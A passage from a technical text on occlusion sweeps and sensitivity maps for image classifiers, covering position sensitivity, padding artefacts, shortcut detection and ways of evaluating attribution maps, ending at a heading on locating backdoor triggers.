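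The 99% figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because fewer than 0.2% of the photographs show Monarchs. A detector that found every Monarch and responded wrongly to just 1% of the other photographs would be wrong in 85% of its detections. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on Monarchs and the accuracy on everything else. This unit's balanced accuracy is 91%. A unit that Bau and colleagues describe as an airplane detector had a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on ImageNet photographs.

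The disagreement is therefore largely about how selective a unit must be to deserve the name, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that this is a question of terminology. "Selective for Monarchs" describes the unit well enough without implying that it responds to most Monarchs or rarely responds to anything else. Gale and colleagues' objection also applies to discrepancy maps, because Zhou and colleagues made them from the photographs that excited each unit most, and a unit's weaker responses may depend on different features or on a different area.

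Gale and colleagues cite a finding by Morcos and colleagues that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance. The ski-resort experiment is compatible with this finding, because the loss it caused would barely show in a test of overall performance. Silencing 20 units almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 percentage points.

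### Transformers and learned features

In a vision transformer any patch can affect any other, so a unit's receptive field has to be measured. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) used gradients to measure the fields of central units in each layer. The models had learned from retinal waves, patterns of activity that spread across the retina before birth. Their fields grew from layer to layer, while those of untrained models hardly grew. Training thus gave these transformers the layer-by-layer growth that convolutional networks have by design.

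Recent work often studies learned features instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained one for each layer of a CLIP vision transformer and found that some features are most active in one place because of something in another. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture caused the activation, which also required a frowning face.

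Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features with this kind of mismatch were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, where they made up about 14%. As a test, they started from a blank image and inserted patches from the original image one by one. The feature's activation recovered much better when they began with the patches that an attribution method ranked highest than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active.

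Such features are a problem for the procedure of Zhou and colleagues, which centres each map on the unit's peak and so assumes that the peak lies over its cause. For "Despair", the shift would put the floor in the centre, and averaging would blur the pills because their distance from the peak varies between photographs. It is safer to leave each map unshifted and look at what the sensitive regions contain. The feature needs both the pills and the face, so hiding either should lower its activation, and a sweep has a good chance of finding both.

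Researchers have also combined occlusion sweeps with artificial networks to study the visual cortex. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, trained one network to turn images into feature maps and another to produce matching maps from the activity of about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They then moved a soft-edged patch, filled with the local average brightness, across each image two pixels at a time and measured the change in cosine similarity between feature maps.

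Wang and colleagues found that several separate regions of an image mattered, and they conclude that the match between image and brain activity depends on parts of the scene that are spread out. However, each feature map has 16 × 64 units arranged across the whole image, and a readout that combines them could be sensitive to several regions even if each unit depended on only one small spot. Recording the units separately during the same sweep would show whether each one depends on one spot or several, without any extra passes.

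## Moving the same object or patch to different positions

An occlusion sweep hides a different part of the photograph at each position. A sweep can instead insert the same thing everywhere, for example by pasting a traffic light into one place after another and recording the score for "traffic light" each time. The result is a position response map. For a starting image x and an inserted stimulus o, its entries are

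P(p) = R(f, x with o at p)

A peak in an occlusion map means the prediction depends on the image content at that position. In a position response map, the stimulus stays the same, so a peak means the model responds to it more strongly there than elsewhere. A classifier that recognised dogs equally well everywhere would have a flat position response map for dogs, but its occlusion maps would still peak over the dog in each photograph.

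*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) presents maps of this kind for classifiers of handwritten digits. Kauderer-Abrams shifted each digit by up to 10 pixels in each direction on a black 40 × 40 frame, giving 441 positions (21 × 21). Each value in a map is the distance between the network's outputs for the shifted and centred digit, divided by the typical distance between outputs for different digits. A value of 1 means that moving the digit changed the output about as much as replacing it with another digit would. Training on randomly shifted digits flattened the maps far more than adding layers or enlarging the filters did.

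### What makes a network sensitive to position

A filter has the same weights everywhere, so moving a pattern three pixels to the right moves the filter's response three pixels to the right and leaves it otherwise unchanged. This property is called shift equivariance. If the network then adds up the whole feature map or takes its largest value, the result is the same wherever the pattern was. A network built only from these parts would have a flat position response map. Fully connected layers, padding and strided sampling each invalidate this argument.

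A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each location, so training can give a pattern a large weight in the upper left and a small one in the lower right. Many newer networks replace these layers with a global average.

Padding is harder to notice. When a filter three pixels wide is centred on the first pixel of a row, that pixel has no left neighbour, so most networks add zeros beyond the edge. For example, a row might have five pixels, one with a brightness of 1 and the others black, and a filter might multiply the left neighbour by 1, the pixel itself by 2 and the right neighbour by 3.

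| Bright pixel | Feature map | Largest value | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 0, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Fifth | 0, 0, 0, 3, 2 | 3 | 5 |

When the first pixel is bright, the response of 3 would fall one place further left, outside the feature map, so it is lost. The maximum and the sum now both depend on position.

The zeros also affect a completely uniform row. If all five pixels have a brightness of 1, the output is 5, 6, 6, 6, 3, because at each end the filter multiplies one of its weights by a padded zero. A second layer with the same filter turns this into 28, 35, 36, 27, 12. The zeros now affect two pixels at each end instead of one, and each additional layer spreads the effect further inwards.

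Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can learn to use padding to detect position. A network with one 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling learned to perfectly distinguish a patch in the top left from the same patch in the bottom right. The researchers then put shrunken photographs in opposite corners of a black square and surrounded the square with an increasingly wide black border. A ResNet-18 could still tell the corners apart when the border was 128 pixels wide. Every pixel in an image of the usual 224 × 224 size is within 112 pixels of an edge, so padding can reveal position anywhere in it.

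Padding with enough zeros for every weight to pass over every pixel would restore the missing 3 in the example. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a ResNet-34 with such padding and compared its predictions for pairs of diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. The predictions agreed 90.1% of the time, versus 87.6% for the ordinary version. Most of the inconsistency remained, and what remained must have other causes.

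### One-pixel shifts

One such cause is strided sampling, in which networks move some filters two pixels at a time to shrink their feature maps. If a filter responds only when a dog's eye is exactly under its centre, and the network applies it only at even pixels, an eye at an odd pixel produces no response.

Blurring the feature map before sampling helps, but the layers that follow can undo the benefit. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) gives an example in which a single spike becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 after blurring and sampling. The same spike one pixel further left becomes 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, but if the next step sets every value below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

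Azulay and Weiss tested classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square out of each photograph, resized it for the network, and then repeated this with the square moved diagonally by one pixel. In another, they shrank each photograph to 100 pixels along its shorter side, pasted it onto a black image, and then moved the photograph by one pixel within that image. The table shows how often the predicted class changed.

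| Network | Moving the crop | Moving the pasted photograph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 | 6.8% | 19% |

Another published version of ResNet-50 did worse, at 14% and 29%. These figures are for arbitrary shifts, since Azulay and Weiss did not search for the most damaging shift.

The second test produces images unlike those in the training set, which seems to explain much of the difference. The two newer networks in the main test changed their predictions only about 10% of the time when the pasted photograph was close to their usual input size, compared with about 30% when it was 100 pixels in size. Predictions were also very stable for photographs that closely resembled training images. Azulay and Weiss conclude that the networks had learned to ignore shifts mainly in familiar kinds of image. This is a problem for position response maps,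 which often use a small object on a plain background.

Downsampling also affects the choice of grid. ResNet-50 halves its feature maps five times, so a shift of 2⁵ = 32 pixels leaves the sampling pattern unchanged. A map with positions 32 pixels apart would therefore not show the effect of sampling, and if the positions were 30 pixels apart, the effect could look like a difference between regions. Averaging the response over several one-pixel offsets around each position would avoid both problems.

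Newer classifiers change their labels less often, but their measured sensitivity depends on which output is compared. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) cut slightly different crops from larger photographs to simulate a very slight camera turn. With DINOv2, a model trained on a huge image collection, the label stayed the same for 97.6% of random one-pixel shifts. They also used the model's internal features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. That picture stayed the same for only 84.8% of the shifts.

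### Blind spots in a traffic-light detector

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) studies an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects instead of giving the whole image one label. The detector found a traffic light in one frame of a driving sequence but missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly.

To look for a cause, they gave the network an input of all zeros. The feature maps should have been uniform, but they contained lines parallel to the borders. These lines thickened from layer to layer, as the disturbance in the five-pixel row does. In a band near the top of the image, they raised the score for "background" and lowered the score for "traffic light".

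Alsallakh and colleagues then made a position response map from images with one traffic light each. The detector failed exactly when the light fell within the band. In a real street scene, a clearly visible light in the band scored only 7%, but moving the whole scene up or down restored a high score. The second test is especially convincing because the light's surroundings moved with it.

Filling the padding with mirrored values from the edge of the feature map removed the band. After retraining, the detector's average precision, which combines missed objects and false alarms, rose from 49.6% to 57.0%. A predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least half to count as correct.

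Classifiers have a related problem with uneven padding. When a 224-pixel row is padded with one zero at each end, a three-pixel filter that moves two pixels at a time stops at position 225 of 226, so it uses the left zero but never the right one. With a 225-pixel row, it uses both. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers on 225-pixel images, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. They point out that objects in ImageNet are mostly away from the edges, so ordinary accuracy is a poor test for weaknesses near the edges.

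### Transformers and vision-language models

The design of a standard vision transformer does not guarantee the same response to an object at every position. The model cuts the image into 16-pixel patches, which amounts to applying a filter every 16 pixels, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. A shift of exactly 16 pixels moves the contents intact into neighbouring patches, but the model then adds different position information to them.

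Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested two sizes of the XCiT transformer with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. The smaller model kept its prediction 83.7% of the time and the larger one 91.4%. Removing detail too fine for each sampling step and replacing other parts of the models that depend on position raised these figures to 99.2% and 99.5%, with almost no effect on accuracy. Cyclic shifts are an easy case, though, because no content enters or leaves the image.

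The accuracy of vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, also depends on position. In *CIVET*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) placed each of 72 simple objects alone in every cell of a 9 × 9 grid. They found that LLaVA-NeXT 13B had different weak spots for different questions. When they asked for the object's shape, accuracy was 83% and 90% in the two top corners and 100% in almost every cell of the lower part. When they asked whether the surface was matte or glossy, accuracy was 81% near the centre but fell to 45% towards the corners, which is no better than guessing.

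In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged nine pictures in a 3 × 3 grid and asked each model whether any of them matched a caption. For each of 10,000 captions, they put the matching picture in each of the nine positions in turn. The right answer was always yes, so a high score could only reflect a tendency to agree, but the differences between positions are still informative. LLaVA-v1.6 scored between 65.9% and 77.8% depending on the position, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B varied only from 80.0% to 84.2%.

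For a smaller sample, Zhu and colleagues also covered each of 400 squares in white. With two other models, Gemma3n and InternVL3, the resulting occlusion maps marked the matching picture wherever it was, yet the accuracy of both models varied by about 5 percentage points between positions. The maps show only that the answer depended on the picture in each position. A model can depend on a picture and still misjudge it more often in one corner, so Zhu and colleagues go too far when they take the maps as evidence that the models perceive the picture equally well everywhere.

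Their other evidence is stronger. The image features that the language model receives matched the caption about equally well at every position, so the bias probably arises later. They suspect the cause is the one-way attention of language models, in which each image patch can draw only on the patches before it.

### An elephant in a living room

Moving an inserted object within a photograph changes both what it covers and what surrounds it, and either change can be mistaken for an effect of position. An empty background avoids both problems because the object covers nothing and has nothing around it.

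Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) also tested detectors in *The Elephant in the Room*. They cut an elephant out of one photograph along its outline and pasted it into many places in a picture of a living room. In some places the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. The detector's results for other objects also changed, even where the elephant did not touch them. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and it relabelled a chair as a couch.

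They then moved pasted objects through 29 images in steps of five pixels and compared the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after the insertion. At 20.6% of positions, the average overlap between old and new boxes was below one half. This share fell to 6.7% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of another object, and to 4.5% when they excluded positions with any covering. Covering therefore seems to explain much of the change in the boxes, although the positions without covering also tend to be further from the other objects.

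The remaining effect may not come from position. Rosenfeld and colleagues examined a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled a zebra. The label stayed the same when they blacked out everything outside the detector's box, but changed to "cat" when they also blacked out the pixels around the cat inside the box. When they filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Unlike ordinary classifiers, detectors also discard boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so losing one box can bring back another and start a chain of changes across the scene.

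Implausible combinations, such as an elephant among books, may also contribute to the errors. To test this, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied objects to new places within the same photograph. The detector still made errors, including labelling a cow's foot near a television as a remote control. This was only a partial control, because the copied object might not belong in its new place and still had the unnatural edges of a cut-out.

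### Separating position from context

Work on CLIP and related image-text models shows how much the context can matter. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) used photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture and asked each model which of four descriptions fitted. The correct description named both the object and the furniture. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 was correct for 65.7% of the photographs with the object on top, near the centre of the image, but for only 10.5% of the others. All 17 models tested did worse when the object was away from the centre, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points.

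An object under a chair differs from one on top of it in more than position, so Chew and colleagues also pasted single small objects onto textured backgrounds, either in the centre or near the edge. The same model's accuracy was 17.2% in the centre and 15.1% near the edge, a gap of 2.1 points, down from 55. This suggests that most of the original gap came from something other than position, such as the furniture competing with the object. But the second task was much harder. If the options were the ten classes in each image set, guessing would score 10%, and moving the object to the edge cut the model's lead over guessing from 7.2 points to 5.1, or by almost 30%.

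The centre is not every model's best position either. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) moved seven image segments through seven positions and reports that *Long-CLIP*, a related model, was biased toward the first and last positions for five of the segments.

Several controls can separate position from its usual companions:

- **Use a plain background.** This removes covering and context together, but the image is unfamiliar to the network. The extreme version, a single bright pixel on a blank image, is useful for scanning a whole model.
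- **Paste a blank patch with the same outline.** Subtracting its score at each position estimates the effect of covering, although the result depends on the fill.
- **Move the whole scene.** Taking different crops from a larger photograph changes the object's place in the frame but leaves its immediate surroundings intact.
- **Mirror the background but not the object.** What was on the left is now on the right, while the positions in the frame stay the same.

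Suppose an object's logit is 6 on the left of a scene and 2 on the right. If the values are still 6 and 2 after mirroring the background, position explains the difference. If they become 2 and 6, the background explains it, through what the object covers or what surrounds it. If they become 5 and 3, the left side's lead has shrunk from 4 points to 2. If the two effects are additive, position accounts for (4 + 2)/2 = 3 points of the original lead and the background for (4 − 2)/2 = 1 point. Flipping the background does not work for comparing top and bottom, because an upside-down street is implausible, so moving the whole scene is better there.

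A classifier may also have learned to use position as a clue to the class. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this with pairs of red and green blocks, where the class depended only on which colour was on the left. In the training images, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. A network with ordinary zero padding scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement, but only 8.4% on images with the two classes' positions swapped, because it had learned the blocks' vertical position instead of their left-to-right order. With padding wide enough for every filter weight to pass over every pixel, the network scored 89.7% on both sets.

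## Finding out what a classifier relies on, and checking the map

The network that used the height of the coloured blocks to tell two classes apart had learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is supposed to recognise. A classifier can rely on a shortcut and still have high accuracy on similar test images, as in the example of boats and water. Sensitivity maps can help find a shortcut if it occupies a definite place in the image.

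### From a highlighted region to a shortcut

In a well-known example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin used a biased set of photographs to train a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the classifier consistently used the background instead of the animal. Maps made with LIME highlighted the snow behind the wolves.

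A map like this shows where the classifier is sensitive, and the experimenter has to guess which feature there matters. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet-50 also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training images contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the animal's pose or size could also be responsible. Recolouring the black sheep and running the network again would test their explanation.

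The most direct test of a suspected shortcut is to add it to images that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with networks whose shortcuts they had planted themselves. In one case they pasted a hospital tag with the letters "MGH" onto hand radiographs of children before puberty, then trained a network to sort radiographs by age group. To confirm that it relied on the tag, they took radiographs without one that the network placed in other age groups, added the tag, and counted how many moved to "pre-puberty":

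spurious score = (images that switch to the target class) / (all images tested)

If 900 out of 1,000 radiographs switch, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues classed a network as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and every planted feature. Calculating the score doesn't involve a map, but the experimenter has to know which feature to add, and a map can suggest candidates.

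Some shortcuts have no particular position. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner affects the contrast of the whole image, a sweep leaves nearly all the evidence intact at every position, and the map may be blank. A blurred background, one of the shortcuts they planted, could cause the same problem, because any part of the blur may be enough to identify the class.

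### Brain scans from two continents

In *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations*, Massaroli, Chaves and colleagues (2025) used occlusion maps to investigate why networks did worse on patients from another region. The networks were built to detect Alzheimer's disease in PET scans, which show how much glucose each part of the brain uses. Massaroli and colleagues trained them on scans from ADNI, a North American study, and tested them without further training on scans from FLENI, an institute in Buenos Aires.

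They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen scan with Alzheimer's gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for a convolutional network, Inception, with two ways of scaling the brightness of the scans:

| Brightness scaling | ADNI | FLENI, 100 scans | FLENI, 594 scans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same for all scans | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
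| Separate for each scan | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Massaroli and colleagues made the maps by covering patches of sample scans and recording the change in Inception's confidence. On the ADNI scans with Alzheimer's, the highlighted areas mostly matched the regions where the disease typically lowers glucose use. On the FLENI scans, the highlighted areas were more diffuse and in different places. The researchers measured the drop in AUC but judged the difference between the maps by eye, from a few examples. Even within ADNI, the maps were unclear for the other diagnoses.

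The maps could differ even if the network used the same evidence in both groups. As the two-class example showed, a probability map looks more focused when the network is confident. If Inception was less confident on the FLENI scans, that alone would make their maps look more diffuse.

The drop in AUC also has several possible causes besides the population. The two-class ADNI test left out many patients with stable mild impairment, who are hard to classify, while both FLENI groups may include such patients. ADNI's labels come from clinical diagnosis, and FLENI's come from biomarkers or from the PET images themselves. In the table, scaling each scan separately cut the larger FLENI set's gap to ADNI from 27 points to 14, so about half of the gap came from another cause, overall brightness. An occlusion map is poorly suited to finding this cause because brightness affects the whole scan.

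A numerical comparison of the maps would be fairly easy to add. For each scan of a patient with Alzheimer's, one could calculate what share of the map's positive values falls in the brain regions the disease usually affects, then compare the average share for ADNI and FLENI.

### Present practice in pathology

Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies of AI for tissue slides and report that most researchers check their maps by eye. Few test whether the maps stay the same across hospitals, scanners and stains. Most validate on slides from the same institution that supplied the training data, where a shortcut such as relying on a scanner's colour cast would still work.

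Innani and colleagues recommend occlusion as a check on heatmaps from other methods. A heatmap from attention weights or gradients shows what is associated with a prediction, and hiding the highlighted tissue tests whether the prediction depends on it. They advise using several window sizes and realistic changes, such as blurring the tissue, replacing it with neighbouring tissue or slightly shifting its stain. They also recommend reporting at least one gradient method and one perturbation method, and describing where the two disagree.

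The review distinguishes causal validity, meaning that changing a region changes the prediction, from causability, meaning that the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. A map of a shortcut can be causally valid without providing that understanding. If a network relies on pen marks or the edge of the slide, hiding them will change its prediction, although they reveal nothing about the tissue. A correct map of such a network should therefore look wrong to a pathologist. Expert agreement with a map is good evidence that the classifier uses sensible features only if other evidence has already shown that the map is correct.

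### Three claims about a map

Suppose a sweep over one of the tagged radiographs shows a high value at the tag. Someone who says that this map is right may be making any of three claims:

| Claim | What it means for the radiograph | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The map reports the measured change correctly | Covering the tag with grey lowered the "pre-puberty" score by the amount shown | Repeat the run at that position |
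| The region causes the prediction | The loss of the tag lowered the score, rather than the grey square | Try other fills and hide only the tag |
| The map generalises | The network also relies on tags in other radiographs | Remove tags from other radiographs, and add tags to radiographs that lack them |

An occlusion sweep almost guarantees the claim about measurement, because each value is the difference between two actual runs. The claim can still fail because of a programming error, such as a reversed sign. A gradient map gives no such guarantee if the reader takes it to show the effect of hiding a region. The causal claim is harder to support because the fill may have its own effect, and the claim about other images always requires testing other images.

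A popular test called the pointing game supports none of these claims. It counts a map as correct if the map's highest point lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues note that this penalises a map that correctly highlights the background.

### Deletion and insertion scores

To avoid relying on human judgement, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two scores that test a map on the classifier itself. The deletion score works as follows:

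1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Set the top-ranked pixels to zero, a few at a time, and record the probability of the class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A good map ranks the decisive pixels near the top, so the probability falls quickly and the area is small. The insertion score starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is better.

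For example, suppose an image has four equal regions. Removing one of them lowers the class probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and removing the others has no effect. A map that ranks the decisive region first gets a deletion score of 0.2, and one that ranks it last gets 0.8.

On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these scores:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
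| --- | --- | --- |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The sliding window, an ordinary occlusion sweep, also came last on VGG16. However, Colin and colleagues point out that such scores favour methods that use the same replacement as the test. RISE and the deletion score both replace pixels with black.

The fill colour can change which region ranks first. Suppose a logit equals twice the brightness of region A plus the brightness of region B, and the brightness is 0.5 in A and 0.9 in B. Replacing a region with black lowers the logit by 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, so a black sweep ranks A first. Replacing it with medium grey, which has a brightness of 0.5, lowers the logit by 0 for A and 0.4 for B, so a grey sweep ranks B first. Both maps show the measured changes correctly, but each will score better on a deletion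 test that uses its own fill colour.

How much of the image is hidden also matters. Deletion removes more and more of the image, and RISE hides about half of it at a time, but a sweep hides only one window at a time. A sweep can therefore miss regions that substitute for each other, such as the two goldfinches, and get a poor deletion score even though each of its values is correct.

Petsiuk and colleagues tried to limit artefacts in the insertion score by starting from a blurred image, because they thought an oval patch of restored pixels on a plain canvas might look like a balloon. For deletion they kept a constant colour because blurring small regions hardly lowered the probability. They describe the aim as "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible", but missingness bias can fool a classifier while much of the evidence is still visible. Scoring every map with several fills, including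 one that none of the methods used, would make the comparison fairer.

### Removing the pixels and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid missingness bias with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the maps found important pixels, the new network should be less accurate.

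They showed why retraining matters by randomly removing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. This reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 0.5%, but one trained on such images reached 63.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, but the original network could not use it.

Hooker and colleagues then tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, training five networks on each altered dataset. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. All 18 rankings came from gradient methods, so the poor results do not apply to occlusion. Testing a sweep in the same way would take a lot of computation. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, and at 169 passes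 for each, the maps alone would take more than 200 million passes.

ROAR also measures something different from a sweep, because the retrained network can learn to use evidence that the original one ignored. Suppose a network recognises the "pre-puberty" class only by the hospital tag. A correct map highlights the tag, and ROAR removes it from all the images. The retrained network can learn to use the bones instead, so its accuracy may hardly fall, and ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant features are gone, which is why they remove pixels in several stages.

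*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, a 2021 paper, ran the ROAR test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and included one perturbation method, the extremal perturbations of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi. Extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM did slightly better than the paper's own method. With Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. After the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, it did about as well as extremal perturbations and Grad-CAM, which suggests that smoothness had given those two methods an advantage.

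Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, investigated this advantage on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They removed either scattered random pixels or a single randomly placed rectangle, using no information about the network in either case. With half of the image gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%. By ROAR's standard, a random rectangle is a far better explanation than random pixels, although neither explains anything. The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so scattered gaps remove little information.

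Song and colleagues also blurred the maps from a range of methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant of the test. An occlusion map consists of smooth patches about as wide as the window, so its shape would probably improve its ROAR result. A useful control would be a map with patches of the same size at random positions.

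### Grids with known answers

Another way to check a map is to build a network in which some regions cannot affect the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, did this with grids of four photographs. They started from an existing test, the grid pointing game, which shows a network four photographs of different classes at once and asks for a map of one class. The score is

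(positive values in the correct photograph) / (positive values in the whole grid)

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test's weakness is that the other photographs may also affect the class score. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may provide evidence for the first dog's breed, and a map that highlights both can be correct.

Rao and colleagues also use a stricter test, DiFull, in which they pass each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and give it its own classification output. The other three photographs have no connection to that output, so any importance the map assigns to them is wrong. The researchers also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. A third version, DiPart, keeps separate outputs but lets receptive fields extend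 across the borders between photographs.

Rao and colleagues tested occlusion and gradient methods on VGG11 and ResNet-18. Occlusion did well on DiFull because hiding a disconnected photograph cannot change the output. Gradient methods were nearly perfect at every layer for a similar reason. Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last convolutional layer, highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, even though only one could affect the output.

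RISE did poorly in all three tests. Its random masks hide parts of several photographs together, so irrelevant pixels get some of the credit for relevant ones visible at the same time. Rao and colleagues used only 1,000 masks, and using more would reduce this noise. But RISE gives an irrelevant pixel the average score instead of zero, so a measure based on positive values will penalise RISE however many masks it uses, unless the tester subtracts that average.

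DiFull mainly tests whether the effects a map shows are real. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot show whether the values inside the correct photograph are right. A sweep with a terrible fill could also pass, because a black square that badly distorts the classifier's output elsewhere would still have no effect in a disconnected photograph. Planted backdoor triggers also provide a known answer, and they test whether a map finds a small decisive region within a single image.

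### Whether maps help people

Even a correct map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that users don't already know about. They tested four gradient methods, TCAV (which measures a network's sensitivity to concepts the user chooses), and a method that ranks training images by their influence, but not occlusion.

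The gradient maps often gave false positives. For tagged hand radiographs, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. Maps from networks that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81. Maps from normal networks still scored 0.46 to 0.61, although the tag hardly affected those networks' predictions. An occlusion sweep should be less prone to this error because it measures how covering the tag changes the output.

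Another of their findings does apply to occlusion. No map can highlight a tag that is absent from the image, so someone who checks only untagged radiographs will miss the shortcut, whatever method they use. The sweep has to include images that contain the feature, and the readout should be the class that the feature predicts.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut and the others did not. These are the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on one:

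| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (a gradient map) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective when participants had no warning. That is fair if "effective" means that people reject the classifier, but the explanations did make them more cautious. With SmoothGrad, unwarned participants gave normal classifiers a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a median rating of 3.

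*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations of networks with and without a shortcut, but someone inspecting a suspect network rarely has a clean version to compare it with.

Colin and colleagues did include occlusion in their experiments with 1,150 people. Participants saw 15 images in three sessions, each with the network's prediction and, for most groups, a map. After each session they had to predict the network's answers for seven new images without maps. Half of the network's answers were wrong in the wolf and fox tasks, so knowing the animals was not enough. This tests whether people can learn something from maps that applies to other images. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three sessions:

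| Task | No map | Occlusion | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 74.9% | 82.5% |
| Two plant families, by their leaves | 75.2% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 55.4% | 53.7% |

For huskies and wolves, where the network relied on the background, the improvement was statistically significant with both methods. For leaves, it was significant with three gradient methods but not with occlusion or Grad-CAM. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. On huskies and wolves, a separate group that saw maps unrelated to the network did no better than people without maps, so the benefit there did not come simply from having something extra to look at.

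A good deletion score did not predict which maps would help people. The similarity of the highlighted regions was a better predictor, with maps helping less when those regions looked more alike in the two classes. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart and name, so people could work out the rule from the highlighted location alone. If a map highlights the ears of both foxes, people can't tell from it whether the ears' shape, colour or texture matters. To find out, an experimenter can change one of these properties at a time in the highlighted region and record the classifier's score.

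## Locating a trigger in an image

Like the hospital tag on the radiographs, a backdoor trigger decides the label even though it is unrelated to the object. Given an image that contains the trigger, a sweep should be able to find it, because a typical trigger is small and outweighs everything else in the image.

### Why covering the trigger restores the label

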